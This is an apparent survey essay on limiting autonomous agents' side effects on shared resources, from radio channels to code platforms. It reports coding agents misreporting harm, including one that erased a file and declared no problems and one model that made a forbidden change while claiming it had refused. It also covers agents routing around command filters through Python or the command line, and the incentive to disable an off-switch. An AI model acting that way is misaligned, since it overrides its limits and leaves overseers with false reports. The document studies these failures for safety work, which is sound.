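# Bounding an autonomous agent's side effects on shared resources under incomplete monitoring

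## The problem: harm to a shared resource that nobody sees in full

An autonomous agent is a program or device that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Many agents work on resources that other people also depend on, such as a radio channel, a code-hosting platform, a database or a public website. An agent can finish its own job and still leave the resource slower, damaged or unusable for everyone else. The people who deploy agents and the people who run the resources want to set a limit on that harm in advance. This is hard because neither group, nor the agent itself, observes everything the agent does or everything that results from it.

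The *operator* is whoever deploys the agent and is accountable for it. The *resource owner* runs the resource or holds rights in it, and is often someone other than the operator. Other users of the resource bear much of the harm and may have no dealings with the operator.

A *side effect* is a change to the resource that the agent's task did not call for and that affects others. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) classifies side effects by properties including how severe they are, whether they can be reversed, and whether the agent can observe them. It also distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as unwanted. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that the scratch is unwanted.

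### A radio on a licensed channel

A mobile network can hold the licence to a channel and leave it idle some of the time. Under *opportunistic spectrum access*, an unlicensed radio looks for these idle periods and transmits in them, provided it rarely disturbs the licensed users. Chen, Zhao and Swami model this in *Joint Design and Separation Principle for Opportunistic Spectrum Access* as a sequence of time slots. In their basic case, the radio picks one channel in each slot, listens to it, gets a reading of "busy" or "idle", and decides whether to transmit. If the data arrives, the receiving radio sends an acknowledgement. A *collision* occurs when the radio transmits on a channel that a licensed user is using.

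The radio gets only the reading and the acknowledgement. The reading can be wrong, and a missing acknowledgement is ambiguous because the receiver cannot distinguish a busy channel from a slot in which the transmitter stayed silent. Neither signal shows how a collision affected the licensed user.

Better detection would only partly help, because the radio detects transmitters and the harm happens at receivers. *Power Control in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Ren, Zhao and Swami, 2008) describes the *hidden receiver*, a licensed receiver that is close enough for the radio to disturb but whose transmitter is too far away for the radio to detect. The radio finds the channel quiet, transmits, and ruins the reception. This happens even with no noise and perfect detection of every transmitter in range. *Cognitive Radio Networks* (2012) points out the opposite error with television. A radio inside a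 broadcaster's coverage area detects the signal whether or not any nearby set is switched on, so it may stay silent when there is no reception to protect.

Each of the other parties has only part of the information. The licensee knows when its own transmitters run. A viewer whose picture breaks up knows that something went wrong but cannot tell which radio caused it. The radio's operator can read a log of channels, readings and acknowledgements, but a collision in that log looks much like any other failed transmission.

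### A coding agent on a shared platform

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it write files, run commands and send requests to other services. Suppose one uses GitHub, the code-hosting platform, through its programming interface (API). According to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, each reply to a client shows how many requests that client may make per hour (5,000 for an ordinary authenticated user), how many it has used and how many remain. The reply doesn't show how many other clients are active or how much capacity the platform has to spare. GitHub also enforces secondary limits, for instance on concurrent requests and computing time. A client can't check how close it is to these limits, GitHub may change them without notice, and a client may hit one "for undisclosed reasons".

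GitHub can see the requests it receives but not their purpose. It can tie an authenticated request to an account, but an unauthenticated one only to an internet address. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's interface. The company has a full record of the traffic but no link to the account behind the agent. Many agents depend on a model hosted by a vendor, which can see the model calls and the account that paid for them, but not what the agent then did. Chocron and colleagues call this split in the evidence the observability gap, and they cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, where the victim and the vendor investigated separately until their findings converged. Owners do not see their own resource in full either. ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges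 resilience improvements* quotes a post-mortem in which an automatic scaling rule monitored a host service but not the limits of the helper process beside it.

That leaves the operator, who has the agent's log. The log records commands and replies, but a command can have effects that appear in neither. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately declared that no problems had occurred. Among the reports that allowed a judgement, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later and 8% stayed unaware. The 83% is surely too high, because people file reports about harm they have found, and the cases in the 8% came from security researchers. The study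 also concerns files on the user's own machine, which the operator can inspect more easily than somebody else's servers.

Checking whether the agent completed its task does little to reveal the harm. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents unnecessarily exhausted their computing environment in up to 35% of cases on coding tasks while still appearing to complete the work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls the general pattern *harmful success* and warns that a finished task may reassure users enough that they miss the damage.

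### Misses, false alarms and beliefs

Most attempts to limit harm put some check between the agent and the resource. The check may be a sensor that reports "free" or "in use", or a filter that labels a proposed command "harmless" or "harmful". It can err in two ways:

- The *missed detection rate*, δ, is the probability that the check reports "free" or "harmless" when the resource is in use or the action is harmful.
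- The *false alarm rate*, ε, is the probability that it reports "in use" or "harmful" when that is not so.

*Recall* is the share of harmful events that the check catches, 1 − δ. For a given sensor, a more sensitive threshold misses fewer licensed transmissions but mistakes more noise for them. At the extreme, a check that always reports "in use" has perfect recall but stops all work.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) argues that some error is unavoidable when checking software. It cites Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A check that judges arbitrary programs by what they will do must therefore have misses, false alarms or both. The theorem gives no rate for these errors, so it leaves open how accurate such a check can be. It also does not apply to a check on one declared request,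 such as "delete this table".

The agent's *belief* is its probability distribution over the states the resource may be in. It depends on the check's error rates and also on how often the resource is in use, which is easy to forget. Take a sensor with δ = 10% and ε = 5%, on a channel that is busy 30% of the time. After a reading of "free", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the channel is busy anyway:

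(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

If the same sensor monitors a channel that is busy 90% of the time, 49% of its "free" readings are wrong, even though the sensor is no worse than before.

### Three kinds of limit

The *harm limit*, ζ, is the largest collision probability or amount of harm that somebody is willing to allow. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the ways in which researchers write such limits down. Three matter here:

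- A *hard limit* must hold with probability 1: the harm never exceeds ζ.
- A *limit in expectation* bounds the average over many runs: E[total harm] ≤ ζ.
- A *limit with stated probability* bounds the chance that a run contains any violation: P(at least one collision) ≤ ζ.

A radio that ever transmits based on a fallible reading cannot guarantee zero collisions, and Ren and colleagues likewise say that a positive allowance is necessary because detection errs. The other two limits, one on the average number of collisions per run and one on the chance that a run contains any collision, are easy to confuse. Suppose that in every 100 runs, one agent causes a single collision in each of 10 runs, while another causes ten collisions, all in one run. Both average 0.1 collisions per run, but the chance that a run contains any collision is 10% for the first agent and 1% for the second, so a 5% limit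 on that chance admits only the second. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent.

The probability of at least one collision can never exceed the expected number of collisions, so keeping the expected number below 0.05 also keeps the chance of any collision below 5%. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability limit is hard to work with directly, and that some researchers therefore impose the stricter limit on the expected count. The stricter limit rejects some acceptable agents, including the one above with its single bad run in a hundred.

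### An identity for expected harm

Expected harm is a product of four factors:

**expected harm = n × u × p × d**

Here n is the number of times the agent considers acting, u is the probability that the resource is in use, p is the probability that the agent acts when the resource is in use, and d is the average damage per collision. If the agent acts exactly when its check reports "free", p equals δ. The agent doesn't have to follow every reading, and Chen and colleagues prove a "separation principle" under which a radio can decide how far to trust a reading in each time slot separately.

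A radio that considers 10,000 slots on a channel that is busy 30% of the time, with δ = 2%, will cause an average of 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 60 collisions. For the coding agent, u is the share of proposed commands that would harm others. If it proposes 2,000 commands, 0.5% of them are harmful, and the filter has 90% recall, then an average of 2,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 1 harmful command will get through. Whether one is tolerable depends on d. A lost packet can be sent again, but in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

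The calculation holds only if the averages come from the right population. A miss rate measured on easy test cases is not the agent's p in service. And d is rarely constant, because an extra request does other users no harm while a platform has spare capacity but may harm them a great deal when it has none.

The available mechanisms act on different factors.

| Mechanism | Factor it lowers | How |
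|---|---|---|
| Sensing before acting | p | The agent holds back when the reading is "in use" |
| A model of the resource | u and p | The agent picks times and places where use is unlikely; a *shield* blocks any action that the model cannot show to be safe |
| A cap on rate, permission or spending | n and d | The agent can act only so often, or can damage only so much each time |
| Monitoring | p, n and d | A monitor blocks a harmful action, stops the run, or raises the alarm early enough for somebody to undo the damage |

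Caps are the only one of the four mechanisms that needs no observation. Even if the resource is always in use and the agent always acts, so that u and p both equal 1, the harm cannot exceed the largest damage one action can do multiplied by the cap on n. Putting a number on the harm under the other three mechanisms requires knowing an error rate or trusting a model. If the true δ is double the assumed one, an agent that acts on every "free" reading does twice the calculated harm.

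### How small gaps add up

Suppose a check misses 1% of harmful actions and misses are independent. After n harmful actions, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% after 10 actions, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 harmful actions, the check can miss no more than about one in 1,950.

Only harmful actions count towards n in this formula. If one action in twenty is harmful, the chance that an action is both harmful and missed is u × p = 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, and the risk over 100 actions is 4.9%. A mostly well-behaved agent can therefore take many more actions under the same check before a missed harm becomes likely, but over several thousand actions it still does.

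The weak assumption is that misses are independent, because the misses of real checks often share a cause. A hidden receiver stays hidden in every slot until somebody moves. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues describe agents that can delete a file through Python when a filter that looks for dangerous command names blocks the usual delete command. A filter without a rule for that route will miss it every time.

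Correlation of this kind changes how misses are distributed but not their expected number. Suppose 100 radios each face 100 busy slots. If every radio misses 1% of them independently, about 63 radios cause at least one collision, and few cause more than three. If instead 99 radios detect perfectly and one sits in a blind spot, the average is still one miss per radio, but a single licensed user suffers all 100 collisions. The chance that a given radio does any harm drops from 63% to 1%. The blind-spot case therefore looks far better under a limit that must hold with a stated probability and no different under a limit on expected harm, though the user who suffers all 100 collisions would presumably find neither limit adequate.

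When many software agents fail at once, the shared cause may be the model they run on. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a fleet of coding agents built on one model and one set of deployment tools, where a poisoned software package or a bad model update degrades every agent's judgement at the same time. This is a stylised scenario, not a record of events, but it shows why an operator cannot assume that a hundred copies of an agent will err independently.

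Persistence also adds to the risk. An agent that is refused may try another route to the same result. In some reports, an agent barred from reading a file with its built-in tool could read it through the command line. Each new route is another chance for the check to miss the harm, so one harmful intention can count as many actions.

A second check helps to the extent that its misses have different causes from the first's. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful actions independently, together they let through one in 10,000. Two filters that search the same command text for the same patterns miss the same actions, so together they still let through one in 100.

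## Choosing what to limit

A limit on harm applies only to the quantity being measured. A radio can stay within its collision limit and still ruin a large share of one licensed user's transmissions. An agent that is penalized for every change to a database may receive no penalty for slowing the database down.

### Light users and heavy users

A collision limit can apply to either of two probabilities. The *conditional* collision probability, Pr(act | in use), is the share of a user's transmission time that the agent disrupts. The *unconditional* collision probability, Pr(act and in use), is the share of all time slots that contain a collision. In the identity for expected harm, the first is p and the second is u × p.

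Suppose user A transmits 5% of the time and user B 50% of the time, each on a separate channel. Over 10,000 slots, the two kinds of limit allow the following:

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Slots in use | 500 | 5,000 |
| Collisions allowed by an unconditional limit of 2% | 200 (40% of A's transmissions) | 200 (4% of B's) |
| Collisions allowed by a conditional limit of 4% | 20 (4% of A's) | 200 (4% of B's) |

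An unconditional limit of 5% would not protect A, because a radio could transmit in every slot and still comply. Chen and colleagues therefore limit the conditional probability for every channel and every slot, so a licensed user loses at most a share ζ of its transmission time.

The conditional limit is also easier to keep when information is poor. A radio that follows its sensor has p = δ on any channel, but keeping an unconditional limit usually requires an estimate of u. When Chen and colleagues gave their radio a wrong model of how channels switch between busy and idle, its throughput fell slightly but its collision probability did not change.

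The conditional limit does not bound the total, though. In the table, B has ten times as many collisions as A. Someone who has to pay compensation for each collision would also want a limit on the total.

On a code-hosting platform, a rule that an agent may disrupt at most 1% of all builds would let it disrupt every build of a project that accounts for less than 1% of the total.

### Measuring change when nobody has listed the harms

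A licence settles who has the prior right to a channel, so a collision is easy to define. Shared databases and file stores rarely come with a comparable list of harms. Two measures from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward, try to do without one. Both reduce the reward according to how much the agent changes what is still possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

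**r − β · d(s; s′)**

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a *baseline* state, d is the deviation between s and s′, and β is a weight.

In the simplest version, d is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to s′ and 0 if it can. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because breaking one vase then costs as much as breaking a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over every state x in the set of possible states S:

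**d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)**

R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In its undiscounted form, this is the probability that the agent ever gets from s to x if it follows the best plan for getting there. A discounted form is also lower when x takes longer to reach.

Suppose a shared folder holds two files, which the agent can delete but not restore. Four states are reachable at the start: both files, only the first, only the second, and neither. Deleting one file makes two of the four unreachable, so the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. Deleting both makes three unreachable, so the deviation is 3/4 = 0.75. The simplest measure gives 1 in both cases.

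Each deletion adds half as much to the deviation as the one before. After k deletions the deviation is 1 − 2^−k, which is 0.999 after ten. The eleventh adds less than 0.0005, though that file may matter as much to its owner as the first did. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. That would solve the problem here, because counting only the states in which exactly one file remains makes every deletion add the same amount, but somebody has to choose the weights.

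*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which is based on the agent's ability to do other tasks. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted total of reward i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

**penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|**

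**total reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)**

For example, suppose the agent could score 10, 10 and 5 on three auxiliary tasks if it waits. Deleting a file would change these scores to 10, 0 and 8, with the third rising because that task needs the free space. The penalty is 0 + 10 + 3 = 13, and dividing by 25 gives 0.52. With λ = 0.5, the deletion reduces the agent's reward by 0.26.

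The gain of 3 adds to the penalty just as the loss of 10 does. Turner and colleagues penalized gains too because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to collect most rewards, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The auxiliary tasks don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in their small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with large random worlds in which a disturbance can spread for a long time. The paper used a single auxiliary reward function, since learning the values of many random ones would have taken an enormous amount of data.

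### Change compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*. It works when the agent is the only source of change, but other users always change a shared resource too. Their changes then count as deviation, and the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in an environment where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a waiting customer. With the starting-state baseline, agents under a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. On a shared database, the equivalent would be to block or undo a colleague's edits.

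The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. It removes this incentive but gives the agent a new one, to undo what it was rewarded for doing. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. Under most versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent and so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

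Both groups prefer the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone, so an effect counts once, when the agent causes it. The agent has to predict delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent places it on a moving belt. Turner and colleagues' basic version made no such predictions and failed the test in which the agent could disable its off-switch.

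A second difficulty is that doing nothing may be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when the result is compared with that crash. A coding agent halfway through converting a database may be in the same position. If stopping would corrupt the data, the agent incurs no penalty for corrupting it in some other way.

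### A penalty is not a limit

In the example above, the penalty for deleting a file was 0.26. If the agent's reward is 1 for deleting the file and 0.7 for finishing the task without deleting it, it will delete the file, because 0.74 remains after the penalty. A larger λ would prevent this deletion, but a designer cannot tell from λ how often the agent will do harm. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, small values of λ allowed side effects. Above λ = 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward. Overman and Bayati (2026) also note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP does not guarantee any particular rate of violations.

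Suppose the agent has three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 |
| Careful | 9 | 2 |
| Minimal | 6 | 0 |

- Under a *penalty* with weight 0.5, the plans score 7, 8 and 6, so the agent chooses the careful one. If the operator values the task ten times as highly, they score 97, 89 and 60, and the agent chooses the fast one.
- Under a *constraint* that harm must not exceed 1, the agent chooses the minimal plan in both cases.
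- Under a *slack* formulation, which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein have proposed, the agent chooses the least harmful plan whose reward is close enough to the best. With a slack of 10% it chooses the careful plan in both cases. If there were no careful plan it would choose the fast one, with a harm of 6.

Slack therefore bounds how much task performance the operator gives up, and only the constraint bounds the harm. When the agent cannot observe the full state, the constrained problem becomes a *constrained POMDP*, which a later section describes.

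Krakovna and colleagues consider constraints too inflexible for a general measure. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, however much somebody wants one. This objection is convincing when the eggs belong to the person who ordered the omelette, but much weaker when they belong to someone else, because a penalty, unlike a constraint, lets the operator's gain outweigh the owner's loss without the owner's consent.

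Overman and Bayati keep the penalty but adjust its weight as the agent works. In place of auxiliary rewards, they use scores from several AI overseers. The penalty is the total difference between the scores of the proposed action and those of a designated safe action. After each step the weight changes by

**λ_new = λ_old + η · (loss − α)**

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the target rate and η is the step size. Harm above the target makes the agent more cautious, and harmless steps make it less so. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T steps is at most

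**α + ((λ_safe − λ_start) / η + 1) / T**

where λ_safe is a weight at which the agent always takes the safe action. The result holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. It does require that the safe action causes no loss, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that the controller observes each loss exactly. If λ_safe = 1, λ_start = 0 and η = 0.1, the second term is 11/T, or 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

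Overman and Bayati tried this on a language-model agent in text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels ethical violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each, target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% produced actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty. At the 15% target, the agent collected about as much reward as without the penalty.

Incomplete monitoring violates the requirement to observe every loss. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to noisy observations whose errors average out to zero, but this doesn't cover missed detections, which always understate the loss. Suppose a monitor catches a share 1 − δ of harmful actions at random and raises no false alarms. The controller then holds the *reported* rate to α, while the true rate can settle at α / (1 − δ). If the monitor catches half of harmful actions, a 10% target allows a true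 rate of 20%. The guarantee also applies to the average per step rather than the harm in a whole run (see the section on risk budgets). Overman and Bayati warn that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Variables outside the model

Relative reachability and AUP compare states, so the agent must be able to observe or predict them. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. The researchers also computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is not feasible beyond grid worlds.

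If the model omits a variable, it treats two situations that differ only in that variable as the same state, so the deviation between them is zero. Raising the penalty's weight does not help, because any multiple of zero is zero. For example, a coding agent's model might cover the contents of a repository but not the queue of other people's jobs. A thousand redundant requests would leave the contents unchanged and incur no penalty, however long the other jobs were delayed. Similarly, a radio incurs no penalty for interfering with a hidden receiver that its model does not include.

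AUP is a partial remedy because random auxiliary tasks can detect side effects the designer didn't anticipate. But a reward that depends only on observed variables cannot reflect a change in an unobserved variable unless that variable is connected to the observed ones.

The undiscounted relative reachability penalty can also miss temporary harm. After a collision, the channel is as usable as before, so every state of the channel is still reachable and the penalty is zero, unless the model also records the lost message. The same applies to an outage that ends when the agent stops. For radio channels and web services, where much of the harm is temporary, counting collisions or failed requests seems better than measuring lost options.

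A checker that covers only part of the state can miss most of the damage an agent does. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine language models as agents on 20 tasks in a simulated company database, for 2,128 runs in all, and compared full copies of the database from before and after each run. Khurdi counted irreversible changes outside the task's scope as damage. One task required the agent to stop until an approval board had agreed to a change, and the simulation's own checker covered only two fields. Three models reserved for the final test caused damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of those runs, the agent altered other fields, such as a description or an implementation plan, and the checker scored all 18 as successes.

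Comparing whole copies solves this problem for a database. The resource owner can make those copies, but an operator whose agent works on another company's platform usually can't. Khurdi's severity scale ignores how many changes an agent makes. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases that it should not have touched, and the run still received the lowest severity because reassigning a single case is minor.

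### What other people believe

An agent can also harm people by changing what they know or believe. Klassen and colleagues call such changes *epistemic side effects*. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, the model Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but declared that it had refused. An operator who read only the declaration would have had no reason to repair anything. Comparing copies of the database reveals the change, but the measured harm does not include the operator's false belief.

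Disclosure causes a related problem. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats sending content to outsiders as irreversible because people who have read a public message may remember it after the agent deletes it. To penalise epistemic effects in general, the agent would need a model of what other people believe, which is harder to obtain than a model of a database.

### Listing the protected state in advance

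Instead of measuring all change, the parties can agree beforehand which changes count. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, takes this approach. (This Chen works on insurance and is not the radio researcher of the same name.) The paper proposes to price the risk of each action before the agent executes it. An action is *side-effect-bearing* if it meets two conditions:

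- Compared with doing nothing, it changes the probabilities of what happens next in at least one designated part of the external state, such as a ledger, a database, security permissions or messages to third parties.
- The agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and at once, within limits on time and cost that the contract sets.

The limit does not cover the model's internal reasoning. Chen measures an action's side effects by comparing the action with a *safe default*, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed deletion instead of dropping a table. The contract fixes the default in advance so that the operator cannot later choose one that makes the side effects look smaller.

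Like an unmodelled variable under AUP, a part of the state that nobody designated is unprotected here. But a resource owner can read the list and object to an omission, which is hardly possible with a learned value function. The first condition also covers only the next state, so scheduling a deletion for midnight counts only if the schedule itself is on the list. Chen further assumes that the insurer can observe the agent's accumulated exposure, attribute it, and update it before pricing the next action. That may not be possible when the operator, the vendor and the platform each hold part of the evidence.

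The second condition depends on what "reverse" means. Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the changed state. They sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility. When one of the two reviewed 148 of these ratings, 75 matched, 67 were stricter and 6 were more lenient. The reviewer mostly approved suggestions from an AI, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a tool's reversibility is often open to dispute.

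Undoing an agent's action can also erase changes that other people made after it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that somebody else had made in the meantime. Dropping a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that another user had added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the starting state would score this as a perfect repair.

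### Listing the authorised changes

The list can also name what the agent *may* change, so that everything else counts as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for office work with emails, calendars and support tickets. Each of its 201 tasks comes with a set of authorised writes, including a few for routine bookkeeping. *Collateral damage* is any successful write outside that set. If a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a series and it cancels the whole series, cancelling the other meetings counts as collateral damage.

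If a list of authorised writes is missing an entry, the check raises a false alarm about a legitimate write, whereas an omission from Chen's list can let a harm go undetected. But the check covers only the writes themselves, so it would pass an authorised write that overloads the server.

Eleven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. The damage rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although Qwen completed more tasks than Gemini.

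Among the runs that reached their goal, 12.8% also caused collateral damage. That figure depends heavily on 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The benchmark counts the goal of these tasks as met whatever the agent does, and counts any write before a clarifying question as damage. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused damage. The benchmark does not measure how serious the damage was.

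Three non-authors judged a sample of writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 writes for which they reached a clear majority, but some writes remained contested. In a further test on 115 tasks, instructing three models to follow a confirmation policy reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% but lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

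## Sensing before acting, and how it fails

Once the parties have agreed on what counts as harm, the simplest precaution is for the agent to check whether anyone is using the resource and hold back if so. This lowers p, the probability that the agent acts while the resource is in use, by an amount that depends on what the check can miss. Radio is the best place to study this because the check is a physical measurement and its error rates follow from a short calculation.

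### The energy detector

An *energy detector* measures the power on a channel and reports "in use" if the power exceeds a threshold. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) calls energy detection the most common approach to spectrum sensing, because it is simple and needs no prior knowledge of the licensed signal. Its main weakness is that it cannot tell a signal from noise.

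Chen and colleagues use one in their simulations. It works in three steps:

1. At the start of a time slot, the radio takes M measurements of the channel.
2. It squares each measurement and adds up the squares.
3. It reports "in use" if the sum is above the threshold η, and "free" otherwise.

On an idle channel, each measurement is random noise with an average of zero and a variance equal to the noise power. When a licensed user transmits, the variance rises to the noise power plus the signal power. Squaring the measurements before adding them stops positive and negative values from cancelling out, so the sum tends to be larger on a busy channel.

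In Chen and colleagues' main example, M is 10, the noise power is 1 and the signal power is 5 dB, or about 3.16 times the noise power. The sum averages 10 on an idle channel and 10 × (1 + 3.16) = 41.6 on a busy one. With only ten measurements, the sum varies enough that the two ranges overlap.

Suppose the radio is allowed to miss 5% of licensed transmissions. On a busy channel, the sum divided by 4.16 follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which falls below 3.94 5% of the time. The threshold is therefore 3.94 × 4.16 ≈ 16.4. On an idle channel, the undivided sum follows the same distribution and exceeds 16.4 about 8.9% of the time, so a radio that relies on this detector wastes that share of the free slots.

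Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other:

| Threshold η | Missed detections δ | False alarms ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 1% | 39% |
| 16.4 | 5% | 8.9% |
| 20.3 | 10% | 2.7% |

The curve through all such pairs is the detector's *receiver operating characteristic*. When signal and noise both follow normal distributions, as here, no other detector using the same measurements can beat this curve. The designer can only pick a point on it, and the next section shows which point is best for a given harm limit.

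Engineers often set the threshold by fixing the false alarm rate, which requires knowing only the noise power. The miss rate then depends on the strength of the licensed signal at the receiver. With the threshold at 16.4, a signal no stronger than the noise goes undetected 39% of the time instead of 5%. A stated δ is therefore a claim about signals of a certain strength, and it guarantees very little if the operator doesn't state that strength. In use, Wi-Fi devices have missed weather radars that they were supposed to detect, as a later section describes.

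*SNR-Adaptive Optimal Threshold Design for Energy Detection in Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Dhaka, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the threshold to the signal strength to minimise the total probability of error, (1 − α)ε + αδ, where α is the share of time the channel is in use. This protects a licensed user who rarely transmits poorly, because missing those few transmissions adds little to the total. If the channel in the example is in use 5% of the time, the criterion moves the threshold to about 26.5. Total errors fall from 8.7% of slots to 1.4%, but the radio now misses 22% of the licensed transmissions.

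### What longer sensing buys

More measurements make the sum less erratic relative to its average, so the two ranges overlap less. They also take time. Chen and colleagues assume that each measurement uses 5% of a slot. Holding δ at 5%, their formulas give:

| Measurements M | False alarms ε | Slot left for data | Share of idle time that carries data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 75% | 42% |
| 8 | 18% | 60% | 49% |
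| 10 | 8.9% | 50% | 46% |
| 15 | 1.1% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

With twenty measurements, the radio gets an almost perfect reading but has no time left to use it. Eight measurements work best here, although nearly one in five free slots then triggers a false alarm. Chen and colleagues also found that the best number of measurements falls when the collision limit is looser, because the radio can reach the same false alarm rate with less sensing.

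Weak signals take much longer to detect. Halving the signal power requires roughly four times as many measurements for the same error rates. Dhaka and colleagues' simulations likewise show errors falling only gradually with extra measurements when the signal is weak. Still, if the noise power is known exactly, the radio can detect any signal, however faint, by taking enough measurements.

### Why patience stops helping

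No radio knows its noise power exactly. Captain and Joshi (2017), in *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector*, list calibration errors, thermal noise and changes in amplifier gain among the causes of uncertainty. Tandra and Sahai showed that this uncertainty imposes a hard limit, the *SNR wall* (SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio). If a radio knows its noise power only to within a factor ρ in either direction, an energy detector cannot reliably detect signals whose ratio to the estimated noise power is below

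**(ρ² − 1) / ρ**

however long it listens. An uncertainty of 1 dB means ρ ≈ 1.26, which gives a limit of 0.46, or about −3.3 dB.

To see why, suppose the radio estimates the noise power as 1, so the true value lies between 0.79 and 1.26. A licensed signal arrives with power 0.4. After sensing for a long time, the radio measures the total power almost exactly, say as 1.2. That could be noise of 0.8 plus the signal, or noise of 1.2 and no signal. More sensing would make the total more precise but would not reveal how much of it is noise. The ambiguity disappears only when the lowest possible noise power plus the signal power exceeds the highest possible noise power, which requires a signal power of at least ρ − 1/ρ, the expression given above.

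The consequences for the licensed user depend on where the operator sets the threshold. With a threshold of 1.15 on the average power, long sensing catches every signal of 0.4, because even the quietest noise brings the total to 1.19. However, an idle channel with noise above 1.15 then always reads "in use", so the radio may never transmit on it. If the operator instead assumes noise of exactly 1 and sets the threshold at 1.25, a signal of 0.4 over true noise of 0.8 totals 1.2 and goes undetected. Longer sensing then raises the miss rate towards 100%. The operator can still meet the harm limit when the noise level is uncertain, but only by planning for the quietest noise and accepting the lost access.

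The limit also applies outside radio. *BCI-Walls* (2022) uses the same formula to predict whether a brain-computer interface can detect consciously controlled brain activity at all, and also concludes that longer averaging does not overcome the uncertainty.

Knowing more about the signal moves the limit. Many transmitters send a *pilot*, a fixed pattern that helps receivers synchronise. A *matched filter* multiplies the measurements by the expected pattern and adds up the products. If a pilot is present, the sum grows, while the noise averages out to zero whatever its power. The radio's timing and the channel must stay steady while the sum builds up, so the filter can still miss very faint pilots.

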